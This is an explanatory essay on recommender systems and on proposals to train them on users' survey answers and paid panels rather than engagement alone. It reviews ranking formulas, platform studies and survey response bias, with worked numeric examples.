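# Training recommender systems on what users say: ratings, surveys and paid panels

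## How recommenders learn, and the proposal to pay people for answers

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as social network posts, videos, songs, news stories or products in a shop. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, using records of the user's past behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day. Most of those records concern engagement, which means actions like clicking, watching, liking, sharing or commenting on an item.

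Platforms can collect engagement data without extra effort from anyone, and a product needs engagement to have users at all. But a click doesn't show what someone thought of the content, so the obvious alternative is to ask them. In January 2021 Jonathan Stray, who has since worked at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested in the Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* that platforms should pay users to answer questions regularly, then train recommenders to choose content that leads to better answers. Judging this proposal requires knowing how recommenders order a feed and where they could use people's answers.

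### How a feed gets its order

When someone opens a feed, fast, rough algorithms first narrow up to billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that user, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues explain in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024). A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to click, like, comment on or otherwise respond to each candidate. A formula combines those estimates into one score per item, and the items with the highest scores go to the top. As a last step, many systems compare the leading items with one another so that a single author or topic does not fill the screen.

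Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the formula at the core of Instagram's main feed:

$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j \, p_j(c)$$

Here $c$ is a candidate post, $p_j(c)$ is the prediction for action $j$ (a probability, or an amount such as expected seconds of viewing), and $w_j$ is the weight the platform gives that action. Other large platforms do much the same. In its published code, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions and gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

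Recommenders learn to make these predictions from logs of user behavior. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes LinkedIn's established ranking model as background to a newer one. The established model learns from the posts members have seen and what they did with them, starting with three weeks of data and adding more every day. Much of what such models learn is users' habits. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking, so someone who likes nearly every post tends to get high like predictions whatever the post.

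Logs can't supply the weights, because they don't record how much a comment should count relative to a click. Instagram tunes its weights in live experiments against a few company-wide metrics. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that the industry has no agreed method for finding the weights that best keep users coming back. They also report that full ranking formulas often contain hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

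In an example with invented numbers, the platform predicts three actions and weights them 1, 2 and 5. Post A is about a quarrel between two celebrities, and Post B explains a change to the local bus routes.

| Prediction for this user | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Like | 2 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| **Score from engagement** | | **0.60** | **0.41** |
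| Would answer "yes, worth my time" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| **Score with the predicted answer** | | **0.90** | **1.06** |

On engagement alone, the quarrel ranks first, mostly because people argue under it. Suppose the platform has also asked some users, about some posts, "Was this post worth your time?", a question Facebook has used. A model trained on their answers can estimate what this user would say about these two posts, even though nobody has asked them. This estimate, the predicted answer, can be added to the sum as a fourth term. With a weight of 1, it moves the post about bus routes to the top. Stray told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that the technique sounds ridiculous but hardly differs from guessing whether someone will click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper already used such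 questions.

The fourth term can also leave the order unchanged. At a weight of 0.5, post A still leads by 0.75 to 0.735, and the order flips only once the weight passes about 0.54. If the model was trained on too few answers to tell the two posts apart and predicts 0.45 for both, no weight will flip the order. How much answers can change a feed therefore depends on both the weight the platform gives them and the quality of its data.

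Some newer systems do away with the separate stages. In *Gryphon-v2*, Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them at Yandex Music with one model, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. *GenPage* (2026) describes a model Netflix has tested that builds its entire homepage at once. Companies more commonly use such generative models only to find candidates, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). Even OneRec, which pioneered the one-model design, increased time in the app by only 0.01% over the old pipeline when it showed its own top picks, whereas letting a second model choose among its 512 candidates added 0.54%. The engineers of Gryphon-v2 also trained its ranking part to imitate a larger ranker that carried the platform's existing priorities, so the system still depends on people deciding what counts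 as a good recommendation.

### From ratings to watch time

The first recommenders asked users for their opinions. GroupLens, a research project that began in 1992, helped readers find worthwhile messages on Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum. Readers gave messages numeric ratings, and the system relied on what the first *GroupLens* paper called "a deceptively simple idea": people who agreed about past messages will probably agree about future ones.

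The designers wanted rating an article to take one keystroke, because readers spend so little time on each one. *GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) describes a seven-week public trial in which 250 volunteers supplied 47,569 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 190 each, at a time when Usenet carried at least 50,000 new messages a day. The ratings revealed personal taste. In a recipe newsgroup, the average rating from all users correlated only 0.05 with an individual reader's opinion, while predictions fitted to that reader reached 0.33. Konstan and colleagues noticed that people tended to give higher ratings to articles they spent longer reading, which suggested that a system might learn something about readers' tastes without asking them.

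Stray writes that it was hard to get people to rate every post they read or film they watched, so recommenders turned to clicks and purchases, and that by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history. YouTube had been maximising clicks, but in 2012 it switched to a mixture of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues note that clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back over the longer run.

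Netflix fits this story less well, because it had plenty of star ratings. Variety reported in 2017 that Netflix had at one point more than 10 billion of them, and that over half of all members had rated more than 50 titles. *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization (Part One, from 1998 to 2006)* recounts that once most members were streaming, Netflix could observe whether they kept watching or stopped, and it needed fewer star ratings. Members would give a documentary five stars and a silly film three, but watch silly films more often. In 2017 the company replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that the thumbs had drawn 200% more ratings in tests.

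Scarcity was one reason for the move away from ratings, but apparently not the main one at Netflix. Todd Yellin, the company's vice president of product, said that behaviour was the more important signal. That is hardly surprising when the goal is to predict what a member will play next. But five-star ratings may also have recorded something else, such as which evenings the member was glad to have spent watching, and a comparison based on viewing cannot show whether they did.

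### Four kinds of signal

People in the industry use words like "feedback" and "satisfaction" loosely. Cunningham and colleagues offer clearer definitions, developed around a one-day workshop with 18 participants from platforms and research institutions. Four of their categories are relevant here. The text below uses "questions" for what they call "surveys".

| Signal | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
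| Engagement | An action that a user takes on an item | A click, a comment, 40 seconds of watching |
| Item-level question | A user's answer about one particular item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level question | A user's answer about an overall experience or attitude, tied to no single item | Satisfaction with today's session |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | Muting a word, following an account |

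Some signals are hard to classify. Cunningham and colleagues class a "like" as engagement, although it sounds like a statement of opinion. One reason is that other people can see it, so a user may like a friend's photograph for the friend's benefit. "See less like this" is a control on some screens and a survey question on others. Star ratings belong with the item-level questions.

The signals also differ in who supplies them. Engagement and controls come from whoever feels moved to act, and a small minority of users often produces most of the total. A platform usually puts survey questions to a random sample, so answers are sparse but the heaviest users do not automatically dominate them. (They may still dominate if they are the ones who bother to reply.)

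Few people use the controls that platforms offer for fixing a bad feed, though platforms keep adding them. In June 2026 Instagram brought "Your Algorithm", which lets people pick the topics they want, to its main feed, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Platform staff at the event where Stray's proposal originated estimated that only one or two percent of users ever adjust a control. Stray pointed out that even a tenfold rise would leave most people on the default settings, so the defaults need some other source of information about what is good for the people who use them.

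### The 2021 proposal

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities, media organisations and civil-society groups, held that event in September 2020. Forty researchers, product managers, policy experts, journalists and others discussed what recommenders should aim for instead of engagement. In a post the following January, Stray condensed the discussion into five recommendations, including better controls and standard survey questions. The third was to pay users for better data.

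Stray valued surveys because their questions can be about almost anything. But people do not come to a platform to fill in surveys, and they stop replying if asked too often, which leaves too little data for accurate predictions. Some kinds of people also reply more readily than others, and when different people answer each time, the platform cannot track how any one person's views change. Stray concluded that voluntary answers had not produced "accurate, personalized signals", and proposed a paid panel whose members might, for example, answer one question a day. Panel members would report on their own experience, unlike the professional raters Facebook already used, who judge items on everyone's behalf.

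Stray suggested that the stream of answers to the daily question might also be rich enough for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward over time. Here the policy would map the platform's data about a user to the items it shows, and the user's answers would be the reward. The aim would be to learn, in Stray's words, "what will make the user answer the survey question more positively".

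The proposal goes well beyond adding a fourth term to the ranking formula. Most recommenders in use are what Stray and colleagues called "myopic" in 2024. They predict the immediate response to the next batch of items and rank by that. An answer about a single post fits into such a system more easily than an answer about a whole day. Suppose someone scrolls past 200 posts on Tuesday and in the evening rates the day 3 out of 5. The rating doesn't identify which posts lowered it, and Monday's feed may have played a part. But with enough days of ratings and enough variation between feeds, a system could in principle learn which mixtures of posts tend to precede a 4. By 2024 companies had used reinforcement learning in recommenders largely to raise long-term engagement, and Stray proposed giving it a different reward.

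Stray makes the recommendation in one short paragraph, without specifying a fee, a panel size or the wording of the question. It is also unclear whether the panel's answers would improve only the members' own feeds or would train a system for everybody. Training a system for everybody would be far cheaper per user, but most people's recommendations would then again depend on a model's guess about what they would have said.

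Spelled out, the argument needs seven premises:

1. What people do with items misses part of what they value.
2. What people say, when asked, captures some of the missing part.
3. Voluntary answers are too few, and come from too selective a group, to guide choices for one particular person.
4. Predicting the answers that people did not give does not fully repair this.
5. Paying people would.
6. With those answers, reinforcement learning could choose content that leads to better ones.
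7. Better answers mean that people are better served.

Stray argues briefly for the first five, suggests trying the sixth, and does not state the seventh. The same post does mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people use it as a target.

The premises can fail separately. Any platform that already gives weight to predicted answers has accepted premises 1 and 2. If its predictions are good enough, premise 4 is false and a paid panel would add little. A platform could also pay a panel and use the answers only to improve its predictions, without reinforcement learning, which would make premise 6 unnecessary. Premise 7 is a fairly mild assumption as long as answers are one term among many. It becomes a much stronger assumption when a policy is trained only to raise those answers, because training will reinforce whatever gets a higher answer, whether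 or not the person is better off.

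## What an answer says that a click does not

The case for paying people to answer questions begins with two claims: people's behavior doesn't show everything they value (premise 1), and their answers show some of what it leaves out (premise 2). Testing either claim requires deciding what an answer should measure, because a rating of "4 out of 5" can mean several things.

### Enjoyment, endorsement and wanting more

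Enjoyment is how an item feels while someone is watching or reading it. Instagram tries to measure this when it asks whether a reel was entertaining or funny. Endorsement is the later judgement that an item deserved the time, and the question "Is this post worth your time?" is closer to measuring that. A wish for more is about the future feed, as when Facebook asks whether users want to see more or fewer posts like this one. For most items, all three agree. For example, a friend's good joke is fun, worth the ten seconds it takes, and the kind of post the user wants to see again.

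Enjoyment, endorsement and wanting more can differ for the same item. A reader doesn't enjoy a report on a famine and may close it halfway through, but may still be glad to know what is happening. Closing it early looks like boredom in the logs. A survey would also miss the report's value if it asked only about enjoyment, and not whether the reader was glad to have seen it. Whether the reader wants more such reports is harder to guess, since someone can value one a day and dread ten.

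In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 young Americans said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings service NewsGuard scores as unreliable. The study can't establish how common this gap is, because the researchers kept only people who had it, though just four of the 38 otherwise eligible people did not. When asked to assemble a feed for an invented person, participants chose more reliable posts and rated the result as more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The researchers used an invented person to reduce the temptation to look virtuous, but people may pick worthier reading for others than they would finish themselves.

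The opposite case is a video that someone watches to the end and then regrets, which the log records as a success. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, through 1,445 social media sessions in a week. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in the same model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after participants had been using a productivity app. Participants reported both the gap and the regret, so someone annoyed with themselves may have overstated both. Still, the regret seems to depend more on the evening as a whole than on any one video, and the same clip might be fine on a Saturday afternoon. A question about a single video could easily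 miss this, so a question about the whole day, like the one Stray suggested, has a better chance of capturing it.

A listener may skip a cheesy song they enjoy because they fear Spotify will play many more like it. They could honestly answer "no" to "more like this?", but a system that treats that answer as dislike will stop playing the one song they wanted.

### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

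Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested premise 1 on real feeds in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter, now X, at least a few times a week. For each person they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed the two sets shuffled together. For every tweet, participants reported the author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also answered questions about its leaning and hostility.

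The newest-first feed is a useful baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow and doesn't use predictions of engagement. Twitter had found in experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So if engagement captured what people value, people should have clearly preferred the ranked tweets when asked what they wanted to see.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first (standard deviations) |
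|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| **Wanting to see such tweets** | **+0.06** |
| **Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only** | **−0.18** |

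People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the others. Premise 1 therefore holds most clearly for politics. Over the whole feed, ranking by engagement did people little good and no harm by their own account.

The researchers then re-sorted each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's feed, this one contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness. It was also more one-sided, because nearly all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by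 ranking the less hostile one higher greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided.

Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may endorse favouring their own political side after thinking about it, in which case asking them will not remove that preference.

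This re-sorting was an unusually favorable test of answers because it used what each person had said about each tweet, while a platform would mostly have to rely on predicted answers. But the pool of tweets was tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Other audits had similar results. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with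 those in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with those in posts that X's ranking promoted. The mismatch with promoted posts was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

But likes and reposts matched people's values well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, probably because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin because the records cover 961 actions by 149 people, and replies were only 6.8% of engagement. If the pattern holds, though, X could fix part of the problem by changing its weights, without surveying users.

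### Why a longer session can be a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how engagement can mislead even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to the host of a party. When a guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

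In their model, a user has an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, the impulsive part carries the user on to the next one with probability $p$, before any thought of leaving. The reflective part still wants to continue with probability $q$. As long as its interest lasts, it gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item and gives up $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Once its interest has run out, every further item brings nothing and still costs $W$. The expected number of items in a session, $T$, and the session's expected net value, $S$, are then

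$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In both formulas the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun. If the net value would be negative, the reflective part foresees this and the user doesn't open the app at all. With $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
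|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

In both middle rows, sessions lengthen from five items to nine, which looks like an improvement to someone who measures only session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only $p$ changes, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. If the platform goes slightly further, the user quits "cold turkey" after a long run of rising engagement. In another of their examples, items that are harder to put down are also more valuable, so longer sessions mean the user is better off up to a point and worse off beyond it.

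A platform can't tell from session length which kind of content it has. A little outside information could settle this, and an answer to "Was that session worth it?" is an obvious candidate, since the two nine-item sessions differ so much in value. But the model assumes, without arguing for it, that the reflective part's wishes are the person's real ones. Premise 2 also assumes that survey answers come from something like that reflective part, but respondents may be hurrying through the question or describing the person they would like to be.

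Users could try to correct the system themselves by refusing items they don't endorse. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much patience this takes. The user gets a reward $r_a$ from a tempting item and a larger reward $r_b$ from a better one, but people spend longer on the tempting item, so an engagement-driven system prefers to show it. Suppose other users' habits also push the system that way. Refusing the tempting item then costs the user $r_a$ now and brings $r_b$ from the next step onwards. If the user values each step at $\gamma$ times the step before, refusing pays only when $\gamma r_b > r_a$, which is the same as

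$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

The left side is roughly how many steps ahead the user looks. With rewards of 10 and 8, the user must look more than five steps ahead, and with rewards of 10 and 9.5, more than 20 steps. A less patient user keeps opening the tempting item, and the system keeps serving it.

Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and signals disinterest. If the tempting item holds people twice as long as the better one and the effort of pressing the button is set at 1, the threshold in the example with rewards of 10 and 8 falls from 5 steps to 3.5. A short survey question could serve as such a button if the platform acts on the answer. Shirali assumes the system already knows how its users behave and responds perfectly, so the burden on real users is probably heavier.

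### What people's return shows

The best argument for ranking by engagement is that people return more often to feeds ranked that way. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users spend less time there and return less often. In three-month experiments in 2020, chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

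Stray himself accepts much of this argument. He told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more time on things that matter to them. Economists have long distrusted stated preferences because answers may predict behaviour badly and respondents may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Users can claim to want more foreign news without giving up the time that daily visits take.

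The fact that users return to engagement-ranked feeds is good evidence that they get some value from them, but weak evidence about how much. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective part of a user decides whether to visit, so a returning user must be gaining something, but the gain could be much smaller than it might have been. If people open the app out of habit, they are hardly deciding to return. Earlier research on more than 86,000 sessions of app use, reviewed by Ahmed and colleagues, found that whether people opened an app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful the session felt, while the session's length did not.

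The experiments also compared engagement ranking with date order, a weak baseline, and the ranked feeds used many signals besides engagement. Some of those signals matter for retention. Facebook removed many of its quality scores, such as those for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. Apparently, part of what keeps people for years doesn't show in their clicks this month, which is a version of premise 1 that a company could accept on financial grounds.

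Survey answers may capture some of what clicks miss. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though some of their other survey models did not. The workshop's participants knew of no clear public evidence on this.

### Clicks as instructions

The argument from behaviour also assumes that people click on what they like because they like it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this with 750 participants and a music player they had built. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the system learned mainly from likes and dislikes, told others that it learned mainly from listening time, and gave the rest no information.

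Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered gave 11.7 of them on average, against 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. The songs were equally random for both groups, so a difference in taste can't explain this. The researchers also told half the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. Compared with the others, these participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within five seconds. They seem to have hurried through the songs to teach the system.

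Some of the effect could come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted. That can't easily explain all of it, because the instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, yet participants who read them gave three fewer likes and dislikes than participants who were given no information.

In a survey afterwards, one participant admitted giving a thumbs-up during the experiment to a Blink-182 song they hated, in the hope of hearing similar bands. Some participants said that on real platforms they browsed in private mode or kept several accounts so that a passing interest would not affect their later recommendations. According to the 2024 paper, nearly half reported clear cases of steering their recommendations in such ways, though another draft by Cen and colleagues counts only about 20% as definite and a further 38% as unclear.

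A like can therefore be an instruction to the recommender as much as a reaction to a song. The same will be true of survey answers once people know that their answers shape their feeds, as members of a paid panel certainly would. This is not a problem for a question like "Do you want more like this?", since people should answer it with their future feed in mind. But if the question is meant to measure enjoyment, the measurement will be wrong when someone calls an enjoyable video boring to avoid seeing many similar ones.

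### How the wording changes the answer

Changing a few words can change what a question measures. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper had often seen significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They had seen the same between answers about whether a post made the user angry and whether it would make people angry. Someone can like a cruel joke and still say the world would be better without it. Averaging the two answers into one "satisfaction" score would hide that difference.

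Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that surveys get closer to what people "want to want", including more informative and higher-quality content. A feed built on such answers would help someone who is trying to read less gossip. It might also fill up with long articles that they never open, because people don't always act on their aspirations.

Companies also choose wordings for their own purposes. Several platforms told the workshop that they had tested different questions to find ones whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. According to former Facebook employees, the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A company can then use an innocuous question to justify demoting posts that it already wanted to demote. The results may be welcome. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook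 added predicted answers to "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But when a company selects a question because the answers match its own measures, the match is not independent evidence of what users want.

Response scales cause trouble too. Workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but 4s and 5s on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar for a post that takes six seconds to read, and in practice it doesn't separate posts that were somewhat worth the time from those that were very much worth it. YouTube has dealt with this by making finer distinctions at the top of the scale, with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

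Stray's proposal doesn't specify the wording of its daily question, and different wordings could produce quite different training data from the same panel. A pleasant hour that the person later regrets would score well on "Did you enjoy your feed today?" but poorly on "Was your time here well spent?" If a panel member answers 4 or 5 nearly every day, even 365 paid answers will reveal little about which days went well.

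## How few people answer, and which ones

Hardly anyone gives a platform an answer a day without being paid. Premise 3 combines two problems, that voluntary answers are too few and that they are too selective. Collecting more answers fixes the first, but if satisfied people answer more readily than others, the resulting estimate will be more precise and still biased.

### One answer in 10,000 views

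Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks its users "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears at the bottom of the screen while the video keeps playing, and one tap on "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" answers it. Even so, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the question appears on only about 0.5% of video views and that users answer it less than 2% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

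$$0.005 \times 0.02 = 0.0001,$$

so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer at most about once in 50 days, on average. The GroupLens volunteers each gave about 190 ratings in roughly the same time, though they had signed up to do so.

The same viewer would see about one question a day, as often as Stray suggested asking a paid panel. Kuaishou therefore has few answers from heavy viewers mostly because they ignore its questions. If that viewer answered every question, the platform would have 50 times as many answers from them.

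Other companies report similar numbers. At TikTok, survey answers also cover less than one ten-thousandth of the videos people see, according to *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024). *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports a response rate of about 2% on a large Google recommender. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) still lists sparse data and bias among the problems the company is working on.

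These rates can still give a platform plenty of answers in total. At one answer per 10,000 views, a platform with 10 billion video views a day, for example, would get a million answers a day. That is enough to learn a lot about what people generally find satisfying. But someone who watches 200 videos a day would give only about seven answers a year, each about a different video.

### Why platforms don't simply ask more

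Kuaishou asks so rarely because questions interrupt viewing, according to Li and colleagues. TikTok also limits how often it sends surveys. Asking more often can cause survey fatigue, in which people stop replying, as Stray noted, and may also answer with less care.

Survey fatigue can affect the answers themselves. Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2023), in *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness*, asked employees to rate remote meetings they had just left from one to five stars. For two weeks, they showed 4,600 people the survey after 1%, 5% or 15% of meetings, and gave one of the 15% groups a seven-day break after each survey. Frequent surveys without a break could make the ratings more lopsided, and the group with the break gave the fewest perfect scores. As the survey stayed in use, the response rate fell and the share of four- and five-star ratings rose.

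Some people were probably choosing five stars to get rid of the survey, so the rising average may not have meant that the meetings were getting better. In the survey's first version, anyone who gave fewer than five stars got a second page listing 13 possible improvements. Perfect scores became less common when the researchers removed that page. Discarding surveys completed within four seconds also cut the share with five stars on both questions by 14 percentage points.

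Rating a meeting is more delicate than rating a stranger's video, because a low score may seem to criticise a colleague. But careless answers are a problem on video platforms too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that TikTok users may answer at random, and leave this to future work.

### When silence depends on the answer

Selective response is the bias that arises when the chance of answering depends on what the answer would be. A low response rate alone does not cause it. If all viewers were equally likely to answer, 220 answers from 10,000 people would give a slightly noisy but unbiased estimate, and a larger survey would reduce the noise.

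Suppose that 60% of viewers are satisfied, and that satisfied viewers answer 3% of the time and others 1% of the time. If 10,000 viewers are asked, the 6,000 satisfied viewers give 180 answers and the other 4,000 give 40. The survey shows 180 satisfied answers out of 220, or 82%. Asking a million people would reduce the margin of error from about five percentage points to half a point, but the result would still be centred on 82%.

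Inverse-probability weighting, a standard remedy from survey statistics, gives more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond. If $y_i$ is 1 for a satisfied answer and 0 for any other, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that this person would answer, the corrected share is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i} = \frac{180/0.03}{180/0.03 + 40/0.01} = \frac{6{,}000}{10{,}000} = 60\%.$$

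Each satisfied answer stands for about 33 people and each of the others for 100, which restores the true figure.

The calculation works because the example gives the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied viewers. A real platform doesn't know those rates, because it doesn't know what the people who didn't answer thought. It has to estimate each person's chance of answering from its records, such as how often they visit or how many surveys they have answered before.

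Suppose half of the same 10,000 people are regular visitors and half are newcomers, and the platform knows nothing else about them. Regulars are more often satisfied, but in both groups satisfied people still answer 3% of the time and others 1%.

| | Regulars | Newcomers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly satisfied | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Answers: satisfied / other | 120 / 10 | 60 / 30 | 180 / 40 |
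| Response rate | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Satisfied among those who answer | 92% | 67% | 82% |

Weighting by the two groups' response rates gives newcomers their proper share of the total, but the estimate falls only from 82% to about 79%. The platform would get the same records if 92% of regulars and 67% of newcomers really were satisfied and their satisfaction had no effect on whether they answered, so nobody could distinguish the two situations using the survey data alone. Weighting removes the bias only if, among people with the same recorded features, the chance of answering does not depend on the answer.

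A recommender can tolerate some of this bias because it only needs to put items in the right order. If satisfied viewers of every video answered 3% of the time and the rest 1%, all the scores would be too high, but the better-liked videos would still rank higher. The order can go wrong when the response pattern differs between videos. Suppose a dull video and an offensive one each satisfy 60% of their viewers, and satisfied viewers of both answer 3% of the time. If bored viewers answer only 1% of the time and offended viewers answer 3% of the time, the dull video scores 82% and the offensive one 60%.

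### Songs people chose and songs they were given

To measure how much selection distorts ratings, researchers need to know what people think of items they would not have rated. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2007) reports a 2006 study of listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, whose ratings influenced which songs it played. The researchers asked each of 35,786 participants to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. They compared these ratings with the ones the same people had volunteered for songs from that set while using the service. The main comparison used the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the songs.

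Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for assigned songs than for songs listeners chose to rate. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both by choice and as an assignment, and the two ratings mostly agreed. The gap therefore arose because listeners had chosen to rate songs they liked much more, not simply because they judged more harshly during the study.

Marlin and colleagues used a separate group of 400 participants to estimate the chance that a listener with a given opinion of a song had volunteered a rating for it. For five stars, for example, they divided the share of all possible listener-song pairs that had a volunteered five-star rating by the share of assigned songs that got five stars. They had also asked listeners how often they rated songs for each of five opinions, including hating a song, loving it and feeling neutral about it. The table matches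 these opinions to the five star values.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance of a volunteered rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

In the follow-up paper *Recommender Systems* (2011), Marlin and colleagues call the dip in the middle column an "apathy effect". Rating was the only way to influence what LaunchCast played, so listeners had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest.

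By contrast, the last column shows that a five-star opinion was 16 times as likely as a one-star opinion to become a volunteered rating, although most listeners said they often rated songs they hated. Much of the gap probably arises because the service tries to play songs people like, so they have fewer chances to rate songs they hate. Volunteered ratings can therefore be skewed both by which songs people hear and by which of those they choose to rate.

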